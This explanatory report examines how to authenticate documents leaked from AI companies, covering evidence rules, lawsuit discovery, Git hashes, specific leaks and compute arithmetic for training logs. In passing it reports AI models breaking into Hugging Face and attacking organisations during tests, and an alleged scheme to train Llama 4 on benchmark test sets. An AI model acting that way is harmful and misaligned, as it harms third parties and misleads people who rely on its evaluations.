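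The simplest evidence is testimony from someone who wrote or received the document. An anonymous leaker can't testify, so a lawyer would probably rely on Rule 901(b)(4), which lets the judge consider a document's appearance, contents, internal patterns and other distinctive characteristics, together with the circumstances. For the heater memo, these might include the test-room code and the reference to test report 215. Reporters use the same kind of evidence, but the court's standard is much lower. The Killian memos might have met it, though a judge can refuse a photocopy if there is a genuine question about the original.

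Since December 2017, two rules have often allowed a written certification to replace a technician's testimony. Rule 902(13) covers records that a machine or program generates, such as a server log. A qualified person certifies that the system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) covers copies of electronic data. An examiner typically computes the hashes of the original and the copy and certifies that they match. The other side gets notice and can object.

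Neither certificate shows that the original was genuine. An engineer at an AI company could certify a training log under Rule 902(13), but a leaker who did so would reveal his identity. The certificates are also optional. Prosecutors in Panama lost much of their evidence from Mossack Fonseca's servers partly because they had no hashes, but an American judge could have admitted similar printouts if a witness had identified them.

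### Proposed rules for AI evidence

American rule-makers have spent more than three years considering whether AI requires stricter evidence rules, and have not yet adopted any. According to Law360, proposed Rule 707 would require a machine's conclusions to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony when a party offers them without an expert witness, with an exception for basic scientific instruments. The rule would probably cover an AI-text detector's result on a leaked memo, but not a log that merely records times and events, because interpreting the log wouldn't require an expert.

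The proposal met opposition. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for 7 May mentions two hearings and more than 70 written comments. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The law firm Proskauer notes that the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, found it too broad. In June the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for further study, and the advisory committee planned a small conference on it for autumn 2026.

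An older provision, Rule 901(b)(9), lets a party authenticate a machine's output by showing that the process produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses the complaint that this wording confuses authentication with reliability. The complaint is fair, since a faulty thermometer's readings are authentic even when they are wrong. But repealing the rule could make it harder to authenticate simple machine records, according to an October 2025 memo to the committee.

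The committee has also worked on a possible deepfake rule at six successive meetings. Under a version it discussed in 2025, the party alleging an AI forgery would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely authentic than not. This would stop a company from casting doubt on a genuine memo just by saying that AI could have written it. It would also set a higher standard for suspicious items allegedly made with generative AI, but a memo typed by a human forger would still face the ordinary test.

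### Why it matters who hands the document over

If the heater company produces the memo in response to the lawyer's demand, it will struggle to dispute the memo's authenticity, because it searched its own files under a legal duty and would have to argue that they contained a forgery about itself. The federal appeals court that covers California accepted production by the opposing party as evidence of authenticity in *Maljack Productions v. GoodTimes Home Video* (1996).

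Suppose, with invented figures, that a company finds and produces 90% of its genuine memos on a subject, and that one forged memo in 200 has got into its files. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.005 = 180. If the company produces a memo that had odds of 1 to 4 of being genuine, those odds rise to 45 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

The lawyer still has to know where in the company the file was. If a press officer downloaded the leaked memo from a newspaper's website, the company may have to produce that copy too, but it would not help show that the memo is genuine. A copy that the head of safety received by email in March, taken from that person's mailbox, is far better evidence.

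### The OpenAI documents in *Musk v. Altman*

A lawsuit has probably made public more authenticated internal documents from an AI company than any leak has. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million. In 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying its founding mission as a charity. *Discovery*, when each side must hand over relevant records, produced thousands of words of private correspondence. The Ringer (2026) mentions emails, texts and an electronic diary that Brockman kept.

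Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) describes two records from 2017 that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers cited when she let Musk's fraud claim go to trial. In September, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, emailed Musk that Brockman wanted to keep the non-profit structure. Two months later, Brockman wrote in a private note that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A B corp is a type of for-profit company. The email shows what Zilis told Musk, but its accuracy about Brockman depends on how well she understood him. The note is closer to direct evidence of what he thought, though a reader still has to infer what "it" meant.

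The emails between Musk and Altman were hard to falsify because each man had his own copy. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes a June 2015 exchange in which Altman set out a five-part plan for an AI laboratory and Musk answered, "Agree on all."

No one else held a copy of Brockman's diary. But he was a defendant with no obvious reason to invent an entry that damaged his own case. He also answered questions about the diary in court, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The published entries are therefore very probably authentic. This is weaker evidence that the selection was complete, because someone who would never forge an entry might still have good reason to leave one out.

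Musk's records contained awkward material too. In December 2016 he wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, another of his companies, that making OpenAI a non-profit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". OpenAI presumably had no copy until Musk's side had to produce the email, so nobody at OpenAI could have leaked it.

*Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, required the lawyers to mark with an "S" every exhibit that both sides agreed was admissible, and to publish each day's admitted exhibits by 3 p.m. Agreements on admissibility usually settle most questions about authenticity before trial.

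The remaining disputes were mainly about issues other than authenticity. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Gonzalez Rogers excluded a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's removal from OpenAI and a former executive's posts about why he had left. Both were *hearsay*, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof that they are true. Nothing in her reasoning suggested that either was fake. She allowed testimony about an article in The Economist by two former board members, because they had written it themselves. Hearsay rules generally don't bar using a party's own statements against it, so Musk could use Brockman's notes against him.

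A document can also be admitted as evidence because nobody objects in time. On 30 April, Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination, which opened the way to potentially damaging evidence about his $97.4 billion attempt to buy OpenAI's assets (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid*).

Authentic documents didn't settle the case. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reports that the judge said during the trial that it "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". The jurors never reached that question. On 18 May the nine-member advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict form covered only the time limits, according to The Decoder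 (2026), so the verdict isn't evidence about whether Brockman's notes described a real deception.

Musk said the next day that he would appeal. His companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas over an alleged conspiracy with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market. *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, gives March 2027 as the date for a jury trial, which may bring out more documents.

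Reporters can compare future leaks with the genuine OpenAI emails in the published exhibits. The exhibits are most useful for checking an alleged email from 2015 to 2018 by one of the same people. But forgers can read them too, and old emails about board seats are little help in judging whether a training log is genuine.

### What regulators can demand from AI developers

The European Commission probably has the broadest power to obtain technical records from AI companies. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including the computation used in training, how long training took, and known or estimated energy use. Some open-source models are exempt. The Commission can demand this file and other documents, and can arrange its own evaluation of a model. It has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of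 its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It can also fine companies for incorrect or misleading answers.

Suppose an insider sends the Commission a log that appears to show 30,000 chips training a model for 90 days. Officials could ask for the company's technical file and compare its training time and total computation with those in the log. They could then demand the original log. The company could falsify the records it supplies, but it would risk a fine. The public might learn little, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets and could confirm the log without announcing it.

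No regulator seems to have publicly used such a power to check a document leaked from an AI company. The Commission's best-known inquiries began after the companies themselves reported incidents. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

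It isn't clear how far the Commission's power to demand records extends. The AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the law covers these incidents. Stanciuc's account includes the counter-argument that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the narrower reading is right, the Commission may have trouble demanding records about a model the company has never released, which are the records outsiders can least easily check.

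American authorities can also demand records. The attorneys general of California and Delaware investigated OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and neither objected to it. Judge Gonzalez Rogers kept their conclusions from the jury in Musk's lawsuit because nobody from either office was due to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have questioned anyone about them. A regulator's private check of a leaked log could face the same objection in court.

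### Publishing, admitting and opening a case

| Decision | Usual standard | What happens if the document is forged |
|---|---|---|
| An investigator opens a case | Some specific reason for suspicion | The investigator can obtain the original and drop the case |
| A judge admits a document | A reasonable jury could find it authentic | The other side can attack it in front of the jury |
| A civil jury relies on it | More likely authentic than not | The losing side can appeal, but seldom on the facts |
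| A newspaper publishes it | The editors' own rule, often close to certainty | The newspaper prints a correction after readers have seen the story |

The standards differ mainly because the costs of a mistake differ. If *p* is the probability that a document is authentic, acting on it makes sense when

*p* × gain from acting on a genuine document > (1 − *p*) × loss from acting on a forged one

Suppose an investigator could uncover a dangerous fault by pursuing a genuine memo, and that this gain is nine times the loss from spending a few weeks on a forgery. She should open a case if the chance that the memo is genuine is above 10%. If a newspaper would lose nine times as much by publishing a forgery as it would gain by publishing a genuine memo, it should wait until it is more than 90% sure. These proportions are invented, and a newspaper's threshold should fall when delay would leave people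 in danger.

In the earlier example, the heater memo had a 71% chance of being authentic after a single check. That would justify an investigation but not a news story. If a reporter later learns that a regulator has opened a case or that a judge has admitted the memo, she shouldn't treat either decision as confirmation. She should ask whether the company has produced its own copy.

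## Documents said to come from inside AI companies

AI companies do much of their work in chat channels, shared documents and code repositories. These systems record who changed what and when, but a leaker usually takes only a copy of the current text, so a reporter gets the file without its edit history.

### Which records carry a signature or a hash

| Record | What the company's system keeps | What a leaked copy usually contains |
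|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | Account names, times, and often edits and deletions | A screenshot, or a text export that anyone can edit |
| Shared documents | Earlier versions and the accounts that made them | A PDF or office file without the earlier versions |
| Code repositories | A chain of hashes, sometimes with signatures | The whole chain if the leaker copied the repository, otherwise loose files |
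| Experiment dashboards | Graphs, settings, machine statistics, and often the hash of the code used | A screenshot or spreadsheet |
| Job-scheduler files | A database of which jobs ran on which machines, and when | A text file listing the machines, time limit and command |

Researchers follow their training runs on an experiment dashboard, and a program called a job scheduler divides a cluster's chips among those runs. Of the five types of record, only a code repository normally keeps its history when it leaves the company.

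Companies can digitally sign plain text when they want strangers to trust it. For example, OpenAI signs the public file that tells security researchers how to report a flaw, so the researchers can check that the contact address belongs to the company. But employees have little reason to sign a job script for a colleague.

A log file can give an examiner little to check. The file training.log, which the user LMN1590 (2026) uploaded to Hugging Face, has two lines, each with a date, a time to the millisecond, the label INFO and a few words about software loading. The page also displays a hash, 4be2da7, and the word "verified", but these belong to the repository that holds the file, and the site would have displayed them even if the user had typed the log by hand.

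### What a Git commit hash proves

Most software companies keep their code in Git, a program that saves a project as a series of snapshots called *commits*. For each commit, Git does three things:

1. It hashes every file.
2. It lists the file names with their hashes, and hashes the list.
3. It writes a short record containing that hash, the previous commit's hash, the author's name, the dates and a message. The hash of this record is the commit hash.

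Each commit includes the hash of the one before it, so changing an old file alters every later hash. Suppose a leaked repository has 500 commits, and a forger changes the number of chips in a settings file in the 40th. That commit and the 460 after it all get new hashes. Another engineer who has a copy of the original, or only wrote down its last 40-character hash, can check the whole history by comparing that hash with the last one in the leak.

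Without a hash from elsewhere, the chain proves almost nothing. A forger who alters the repository can have Git recalculate all 461 hashes in moments, and the repository will then pass Git's checks. A forger can also build a repository from nothing. Git takes the author's name and the date from the user's settings, so anyone can create a commit in a famous researcher's name and date it 2023. Engineers can sign commits with a secret key, which ties the commits to the holder of that key, but signing is optional.

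The best evidence is a leaked hash that matches one the company publishes later. If a company releases its code and commit history a year after a leak and the hashes match, the leaker must have had the real repository. This test doesn't work for code that was already public at the time of the leak.

Reporters should also insist on the full hash. People often quote only its first seven characters, which have about 268 million possible values (16 to the power of 7). A forger with an ordinary computer can match those seven in minutes by trying trivial changes to a commit message. Matching all 40 characters of an existing hash this way is far beyond any computer.

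### Contracts and company rules

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported on the papers that OpenAI gave to departing employees. According to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024), people who refused to sign restrictive agreements faced losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Sam Altman wrote on X that he "did not know this was happening".

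Vox then published signed company papers. Business Insider describes incorporation documents dated 10 April 2023 and signed by Altman. Gizmodo reports that chief strategy officer Jason Kwon had signed some of the provisions for taking back equity, and that chief operating officer Brad Lightcap had signed the non-disclosure agreement. In a message to staff, quoted from Vox by the blogger Hasnain, Kwon acknowledged that the provision had existed since 2019 and said his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

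A contract is easier to authenticate than an internal memo because the other party has a copy. Any former employee could compare Vox's text with their own departure papers. That check and Kwon's acknowledgement were enough to establish that the provision was real, so the signatures mattered mainly in the argument over what the executives knew. A signature is good evidence that someone approved a document, but weaker evidence that they read every clause, especially in a long set of incorporation papers. Fortune (2025) reports that a former OpenAI researcher, Todor Markov, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he had known. Markov by then worked for a competitor, Anthropic, and his declaration does not address whether the papers were authentic.

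Meta's chatbot rules were even easier to authenticate. *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports* (Horwitz, 2025) revealed an internal document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Jeff Horwitz had earlier led the Facebook Files reporting. Computing's *Meta’s AI guidelines allowed chatbots to engage in sexualised chats with minors* gives the document's title as "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" and reports that Meta confirmed its authenticity.

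Meta also removed passages after Reuters asked about them. But the company called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policy, according to *Meta's internal AI rules let chatbots use romantic language with minors* (2025). It was therefore still unclear whether the authentic rulebook accurately described Meta's rules. Senator Markey's office objected in a letter to Meta that the company had not revised the rules until the Reuters report made them public. Records of how staff had applied the document would be better evidence than either side's description of it.

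### The Google memo

On 4 May 2023 the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published a memo by an unnamed Google researcher, who argued that open-source AI would overtake both Google and OpenAI. Patel and Ahmad (2023) write in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* that an anonymous person had shared the memo on a public Discord server. They say they verified it but don't say how, so readers can't judge how often a forgery would pass the same check. They also removed the memo's links to internal web pages. Those links were probably the hardest detail for an outsider to invent, though only someone at Google could have tested them.

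In *Leaked Google document*, the software developer Willison (2023) thought the memo looked real and found the analysis worth reading even if it wasn't. This approach is sensible for an argument, which a reader can assess without knowing who made it, but it wouldn't work for a claim about Google's unreleased models.

The next day Fortune (2023) named the author as Luke Sernau, a Google engineer who had posted the memo on an internal system in early April. A person familiar with the matter said employees had shared it thousands of times. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in an interview about two months later that he thought the memo was real, though he had not read it in detail and disagreed with its conclusions. The named author and the large number of internal readers are better evidence of authenticity than Hassabis's impression. The memo is almost certainly authentic as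 one engineer's opinion, but it did not state Google's position, as SemiAnalysis pointed out when it published the text.

### Two technical accusations

In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman, people began to confuse two alleged letters about a system called Q*. Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two people who said that staff had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* notes that a source told The Verge the board never received such a letter.

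The other letter appeared on the anonymous forum 4chan, with parts blacked out. Its writer claimed that Q* had found a way to break AES-192, a standard encryption method, and linked this to an NSA project called TUNDRA. The project was real, but the German magazine Der Spiegel had published the NSA document that described it, so a hoaxer could have found the name there.

WinBuzzer (2023) reported that most people thought a troll wrote the letter, but left open the possibility that it was true, since Meta's Llama model had also leaked on 4chan. The Llama leak is weak evidence for the letter, because anyone who downloaded Llama could run it and see that it worked, and outsiders had no similar way to test the letter. Altman told an interviewer on 30 November that he had "no particular comment on that unfortunate leak", but Turing Church's *The OpenAI drama* acknowledges that he may not have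 meant the 4chan letter. If he was answering a question about the Reuters story, his words are not evidence about the letter.

Nobody has authenticated the 4chan letter. OpenAI could have supported the letter's main claim by decrypting a message chosen by outsiders, but it had no reason to take a test set by an anonymous poster. Outsiders can't prove the letter false either, because a company could have a way to decrypt such messages and keep it secret. The letter is best treated as a hoax because its claim is so extraordinary and the evidence for it so poor.

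The accusation against Meta in April 2025 was more ordinary and is harder to dismiss. Someone claiming to have worked on its new Llama 4 models posted on 1point3acres, a Chinese-language forum in North America. According to VentureBeat, the poster alleged that managers "suggested blending test sets from various benchmarks during the post-training process". A model trained on the test questions can score well without being more capable.

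The post had no internal document attached, so there was nothing to authenticate except the poster's identity. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* reports that the poster claimed to have resigned and to have asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report, and linked the recent departure of Joelle Pineau, the company's head of AI research, to the affair. These details do little to establish who the poster was, because Pineau's departure was public and almost anyone's name would be missing from the report. A reporter would have needed proof of employment and confirmation from a colleague on the same team.

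ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, called the claim "simply not true". His denial was specific, but it was also fairly safe to make because much of the evidence that could disprove it was inside Meta.

Meta had, however, entered a chat-optimised version in LM Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the company labelled that version "experimental" but didn't explain that its results differed from those of the model people could download. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

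LeCun described a different practice from the one alleged in the forum post, so his statement does not confirm the post. A company can pick the best version of a model for each test without having trained any version on the test questions. His statement does make it more believable that the team was under pressure to produce good numbers, but whether Meta trained Llama 4 on test sets remains open.

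### Anthropic's drafts and source code

Two leaks from Anthropic in March 2026 were much easier to authenticate because the files were on systems the company used or in software it had released. Fortune (2026) found a draft blog post about an unannounced model, Claude Mythos, in a data store that anyone could search. Two security researchers assessed the material separately at the magazine's request. Quartz reports that one of them, Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, counted nearly 3,000 files that had not appeared on Anthropic's public pages. The company blamed human error in setting up a content-management tool, closed the data store and confirmed that it was testing the model.

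The reporters could see where the files were before they asked for comment, so a denial would have been pointless. Anthropic's confirmation was less informative about the model's quality. A spokesperson called the model "a step change", but a company gains from agreeing with a draft that flatters its own product.

Copies of the post appeared elsewhere in two versions. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) found that they differed only in the model's name, which was Mythos in one and Capybara in the other. Anthropic said the documents were early drafts, and it had apparently been choosing between two names, which would explain a difference that would usually suggest tampering. The Decoder also noted that the copies matched Fortune's reporting, but that is weak evidence by itself because a forger could have written them from the article after Anthropic closed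 the store.

Days later, Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. Nolan (2026) reports that the leak contained around 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files, and the company confirmed that a release had contained some internal code. Anyone with an untouched copy of that release could compare it with the code circulating online, so they did not have to rely on Anthropic's confirmation alone.

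### Two DeepSeek leaks

Early in 2026, a screenshot circulated of supposed test results for DeepSeek V4, a then unreleased Chinese model. It showed a score of 83.7% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults. AI Insight Log reported in *DeepSeek V4 Benchmark Leak Fuels Talk of a New Coding King* that readers objected that another score, 99.4% on the AIME mathematics exam, was mathematically impossible. Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, also rejected the claim.

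Arithmetic alone can't rule out an AIME score of 99.4%, because developers often average many attempts. The AIME has two papers of 15 questions each. A single attempt at both can't produce 99.4%, since one mistake gives 96.7% and none gives 100%. But 16 attempts produce 480 answers, and three mistakes among them give 99.4%.

The released model provided a better check on the screenshot. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, measured DeepSeek V4 Pro at 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, almost ten points below the score in the screenshot. Different test conditions can shift a score by several points, so the gap alone doesn't prove forgery. But the gap and Sevilla's rejection together make fabrication very likely.

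A 42-page PDF in Chinese, leaked that July, is still unconfirmed. It is supposedly a transcript of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, speaking to investors on 20 May. According to a note in the file, quoted by 姚 (2026) in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, speech-recognition software transcribed a recording of about 3 hours 44 minutes, and AI tidied the text without separating the speakers. The note adds that some names and numbers may be wrong and refers readers to the original recording, which 姚 could not find.

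Even a faithful transcript could therefore contain a figure that Liang never gave. Some of the disputed figures concern computing power. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) summarises him as saying that DeepSeek had the equivalent of 20,000 of Nvidia's H-class chips and was trying to catch up with American developers while using a twentieth of their computing power. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that Huawei had apparently allocated the company 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips.

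Several pieces of evidence suggest that the transcript records a real meeting:

- Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed*, described a four-hour investor meeting on 18 June, a month before the PDF appeared. A forger could have read that article too.
- The Chinese newspaper National Business Daily reported that an institution involved in the investment had vouched for the content. This is the best evidence, but someone at the meeting probably made the recording, so the unnamed institution and the leaker could be the same.
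- Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, compared Liang's pricing rule, under which hardware pays for itself in ten months, with the 545% profit margin that DeepSeek had published in 2025. If hardware lasts five years, that rule brings in six times its cost (60 ÷ 10), close to the 6.45 times implied by the published margin. But the margin was public, so a forger could have worked backwards from it.
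- Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that the company suspended a funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments to investors. Their news agency, Bloomberg, had not verified the transcript.

If the pause happened for that reason, it is fairly strong evidence that real remarks had leaked, because a company that had leaked nothing could simply have called the PDF a fake. According to 新浪科技's *交流会纪要外泄影响DeepSeek融资？* (2026), an unnamed DeepSeek insider dismissed reports about the leak's effect on the funding round as mostly false or guesswork, but that doesn't amount to calling the transcript forged.

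The text's similarity to how Liang speaks is weak evidence that it is authentic, though it convinced many readers. A forger could have imitated his two long interviews from 2023 and 2024, which are public.

EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* reports that DeepSeek had still not officially confirmed the transcript by late October. ChinaTalk quotes a remark from it that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". The company could hardly confirm that remark without creating legal trouble for itself, so its silence is weak evidence against the transcript's authenticity. The transcript is probably a rough record of a real meeting. An investor who attended could confirm what number of chips Liang stated, but not whether the number was correct.

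### Whether policy documents are easier to settle

| Leak | Company's reply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google memo | A senior executive thought it was real | Almost certainly authentic |
| Q* encryption letter | No clear reply | Never authenticated, probably a hoax |
| OpenAI exit papers | Acknowledged the provision | Authentic |
| Llama 4 post | Denied the accusation | Open |
| Meta chatbot rules | Confirmed | Authentic |
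| DeepSeek V4 scores | None reported | Very probably fabricated |
| Claude Mythos drafts | Confirmed | Authentic |
| Claude Code source | Confirmed | Authentic |
| DeepSeek transcript | No official reply | Probably genuine, figures unchecked |

The companies confirmed both leaks of policy documents, OpenAI's and Meta's, but only two of the six leaks with mainly technical or business content. The Google memo is an opinion piece and belongs in neither group. At first sight, this fits what one might expect: a company's own confirmation settles most policy leaks, while technical claims stay open because only the company can verify them.

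Eight cases are too few to support the rule. If the type of document made no difference, and companies confirmed four of the eight leaks at random, both policy leaks would be among the four about 21% of the time (4/8 × 3/7). The cases also reached the public in different ways. Reporters obtained the policy documents and questioned the companies about them, while the Q* and Llama 4 accusations began as anonymous forum posts. Newsrooms probably also drop policy documents they can't confirm, so the count leaves those out.

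How easily a leaked record can be checked seems to depend less on its subject than on who else has a copy or can test the claim. Former employees had OpenAI's contracts, users had the Claude Code release, and CAISI could test DeepSeek V4. Outsiders could also examine the models in the disputes over Huawei's Pangu and Mistral's Miqu. A 2026 breach at Mercor, which provides training data to several AI developers, showed that suppliers may hold records too. The number of chips DeepSeek owns is harder to check because few people outside the company would know it.

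None of these leaks was a training log or a cluster configuration, the two types of file that outsiders would find hardest to judge. No newsroom seems to have publicly authenticated a file of either type from a major AI developer.

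## Testing whether a training log or cluster configuration is internally possible

A reporter can check the arithmetic in a leaked training log, even though she has no customers or former directors to phone. The model's size, the amount of text, the number of chips and the elapsed time constrain one another, and so do the failures, restarts and saved copies of the model.

### What a real log contains

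Engineers keep a diary of a large training run, and the training software writes its own record. In 2022 Meta published the diary for OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers that training sets. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes two months of problems training it on 992 Nvidia A100 chips. Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, and the team replaced over 100 machines. When the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, rose sharply, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and made smaller adjustments at each step. They also tried a different training algorithm, but switched back when progress stalled.

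The software's record is more monotonous. An invented excerpt might look like this:

```
14:02:11  step 412000  loss 1.871  grad 0.21  5.92 s  396 TFLOP/s
14:02:17  step 412001  loss 1.858  grad 0.20  5.90 s  397 TFLOP/s
14:02:23  step 412002  loss 1.880  grad 0.22  5.95 s  394 TFLOP/s
```

In each step, the chips process a batch of text, measure the model's error and adjust its parameters. "Grad" measures how sharply the error changes as the parameters change, and the last column gives each chip's speed in trillions of operations per second.

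OPT is now old, as is Llama 3, which Meta described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), but newer disclosures are available. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model trained on roughly 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses measurements from 504 B200 chips that trained Solar Open, a model from the Korean company Upstage. Marin, a Stanford project, publishes its code, data and training logs (Kilaru and Hall, *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, 2025). An examiner can compare a leaked log with all of these, though none covers a model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

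### How long a run should take

A simple rule gives the amount of arithmetic in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A *token* is a word or part of a word. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or about 4 more per parameter.

Suppose a leaked log describes a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text. The rule gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta budgeted for its largest Llama 3 model. Suppose also that the log lists 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, the number Meta used. Each can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual kind when Meta trained Llama 3. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. *Model FLOP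 utilisation* (MFU) is the share of their peak speed that goes into training the model:

MFU = operations ÷ (chips × peak speed × seconds)

At an MFU of 40%, the run takes about 5.6 million seconds, or 64 days. If the log shows it finishing in 30 days, the MFU must have been about 86%. Llama 3 achieved 38% to 43%. ByteDance reached 55.2% on 12,288 chips, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), and *EngGPT2* (2026) reports 21% for its main training phase. A 30-day run is therefore very hard to believe, and a run of less than about 26 days would be impossible because the MFU would exceed 100%.

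A run that took longer than the rule predicts is much less suspicious than one that took less time. OPT-175B would have taken about 25 days to train at its best reported speed. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that it took about 57. The analysis *opt 175b* estimates from the logbook that the job was running only 51.7% to 58.9% of the time.

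Genuine figures can agree closely. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports training a small model for 50,863 steps of about 0.70 seconds on 80 chips. That comes to 791 chip-hours, and the paper gives 790. Its 100 billion tokens, spread over those steps, come to almost exactly 960 passages of 2,048 tokens per step, or 12 per chip. The rule implies a speed of 359 trillion operations per second per chip, 6% below the reported 382. A gap of this size is normal because the rule leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with one another.

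But real documents contain mistakes too. The Llama 3 paper attributes 148 of 419 interruptions to faulty chips and gives this as 30.1%, but the correct figure is 35.3%. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* repeats the wrong percentage. *EngGPT2* reports about 2,000 chip-hours for one phase, but also about 20 hours on up to 512 chips, which could be as many as 10,240 chip-hours. Perhaps the phase used all 512 chips only briefly. Mistakes like these are weak evidence of forgery in a summary that a person typed, but they are more serious in a log generated by software, because a program calculates the speed from the step time and shouldn't get it wrong.

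### Innocent explanations for an impossible speed

Before calling the 30-day log a forgery, an examiner should recalculate the MFU under other assumptions:

| If in fact | MFU over 30 days | What the log or configuration should also contain |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses only 40 billion of its parameters for each token | 9% | Statistics on how it divides tokens among its parts |
| The chips used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles their peak | 43% | Settings for 8-bit numbers |
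| The chips were GB200s, with a peak of 2,500 trillion | 34% | The chip's name and a matching rack layout |
| The log covers only the second half of the run | 43% | A first line far above step 0 |

The kind of model in the top row is called *sparse* and is now common. Microsoft's model has 962 billion parameters but uses only 34.7 billion for each token. An examiner who put the total into the rule would overestimate the arithmetic by a factor of 28 and calculate an MFU above 500% for a genuine log.

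Microsoft did part of the work in eight-bit arithmetic but still measured MFU against the chips' 16-bit peak, so a very efficient run could in principle exceed 100%. Some teams, though not Microsoft, also count operations that the chips repeat to save memory, which can make the reported speed about a third higher than the rule implies.

Better methods can also raise the MFU. At ByteDance's 55.2%, the example run would still take about 47 days, so an improvement of that size doesn't explain a 30-day run.

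When figures for the same training run disagree, the most common innocent explanation is probably that the records are partial. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists chip-hours for a released model but excludes tests, retries and discarded runs. One row of the same table, however, counts all the time reserved on the cluster, including start-up and recovery. *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (2026) removes unusually slow steps before calculating its chip-hours, so its totals differ from what the cluster's owner would bill.

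An explanation has to fit the rest of the log. If the leaker says the model was sparse, the MFU falls to 9%, and the examiner should ask why such an expensive cluster ran so slowly. The rule applies only to training on existing text. In reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and is trained on its scores, the chips spend much of their time generating answers, so the calculation is different.

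### How many failures to expect

In most large runs all the chips work in step, so one broken chip can stop the whole job. Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips. At the same rate, a run on 8,000 chips for 30 days should have about 114:

419 ÷ (16,384 × 54) × (8,000 × 30) ≈ 114

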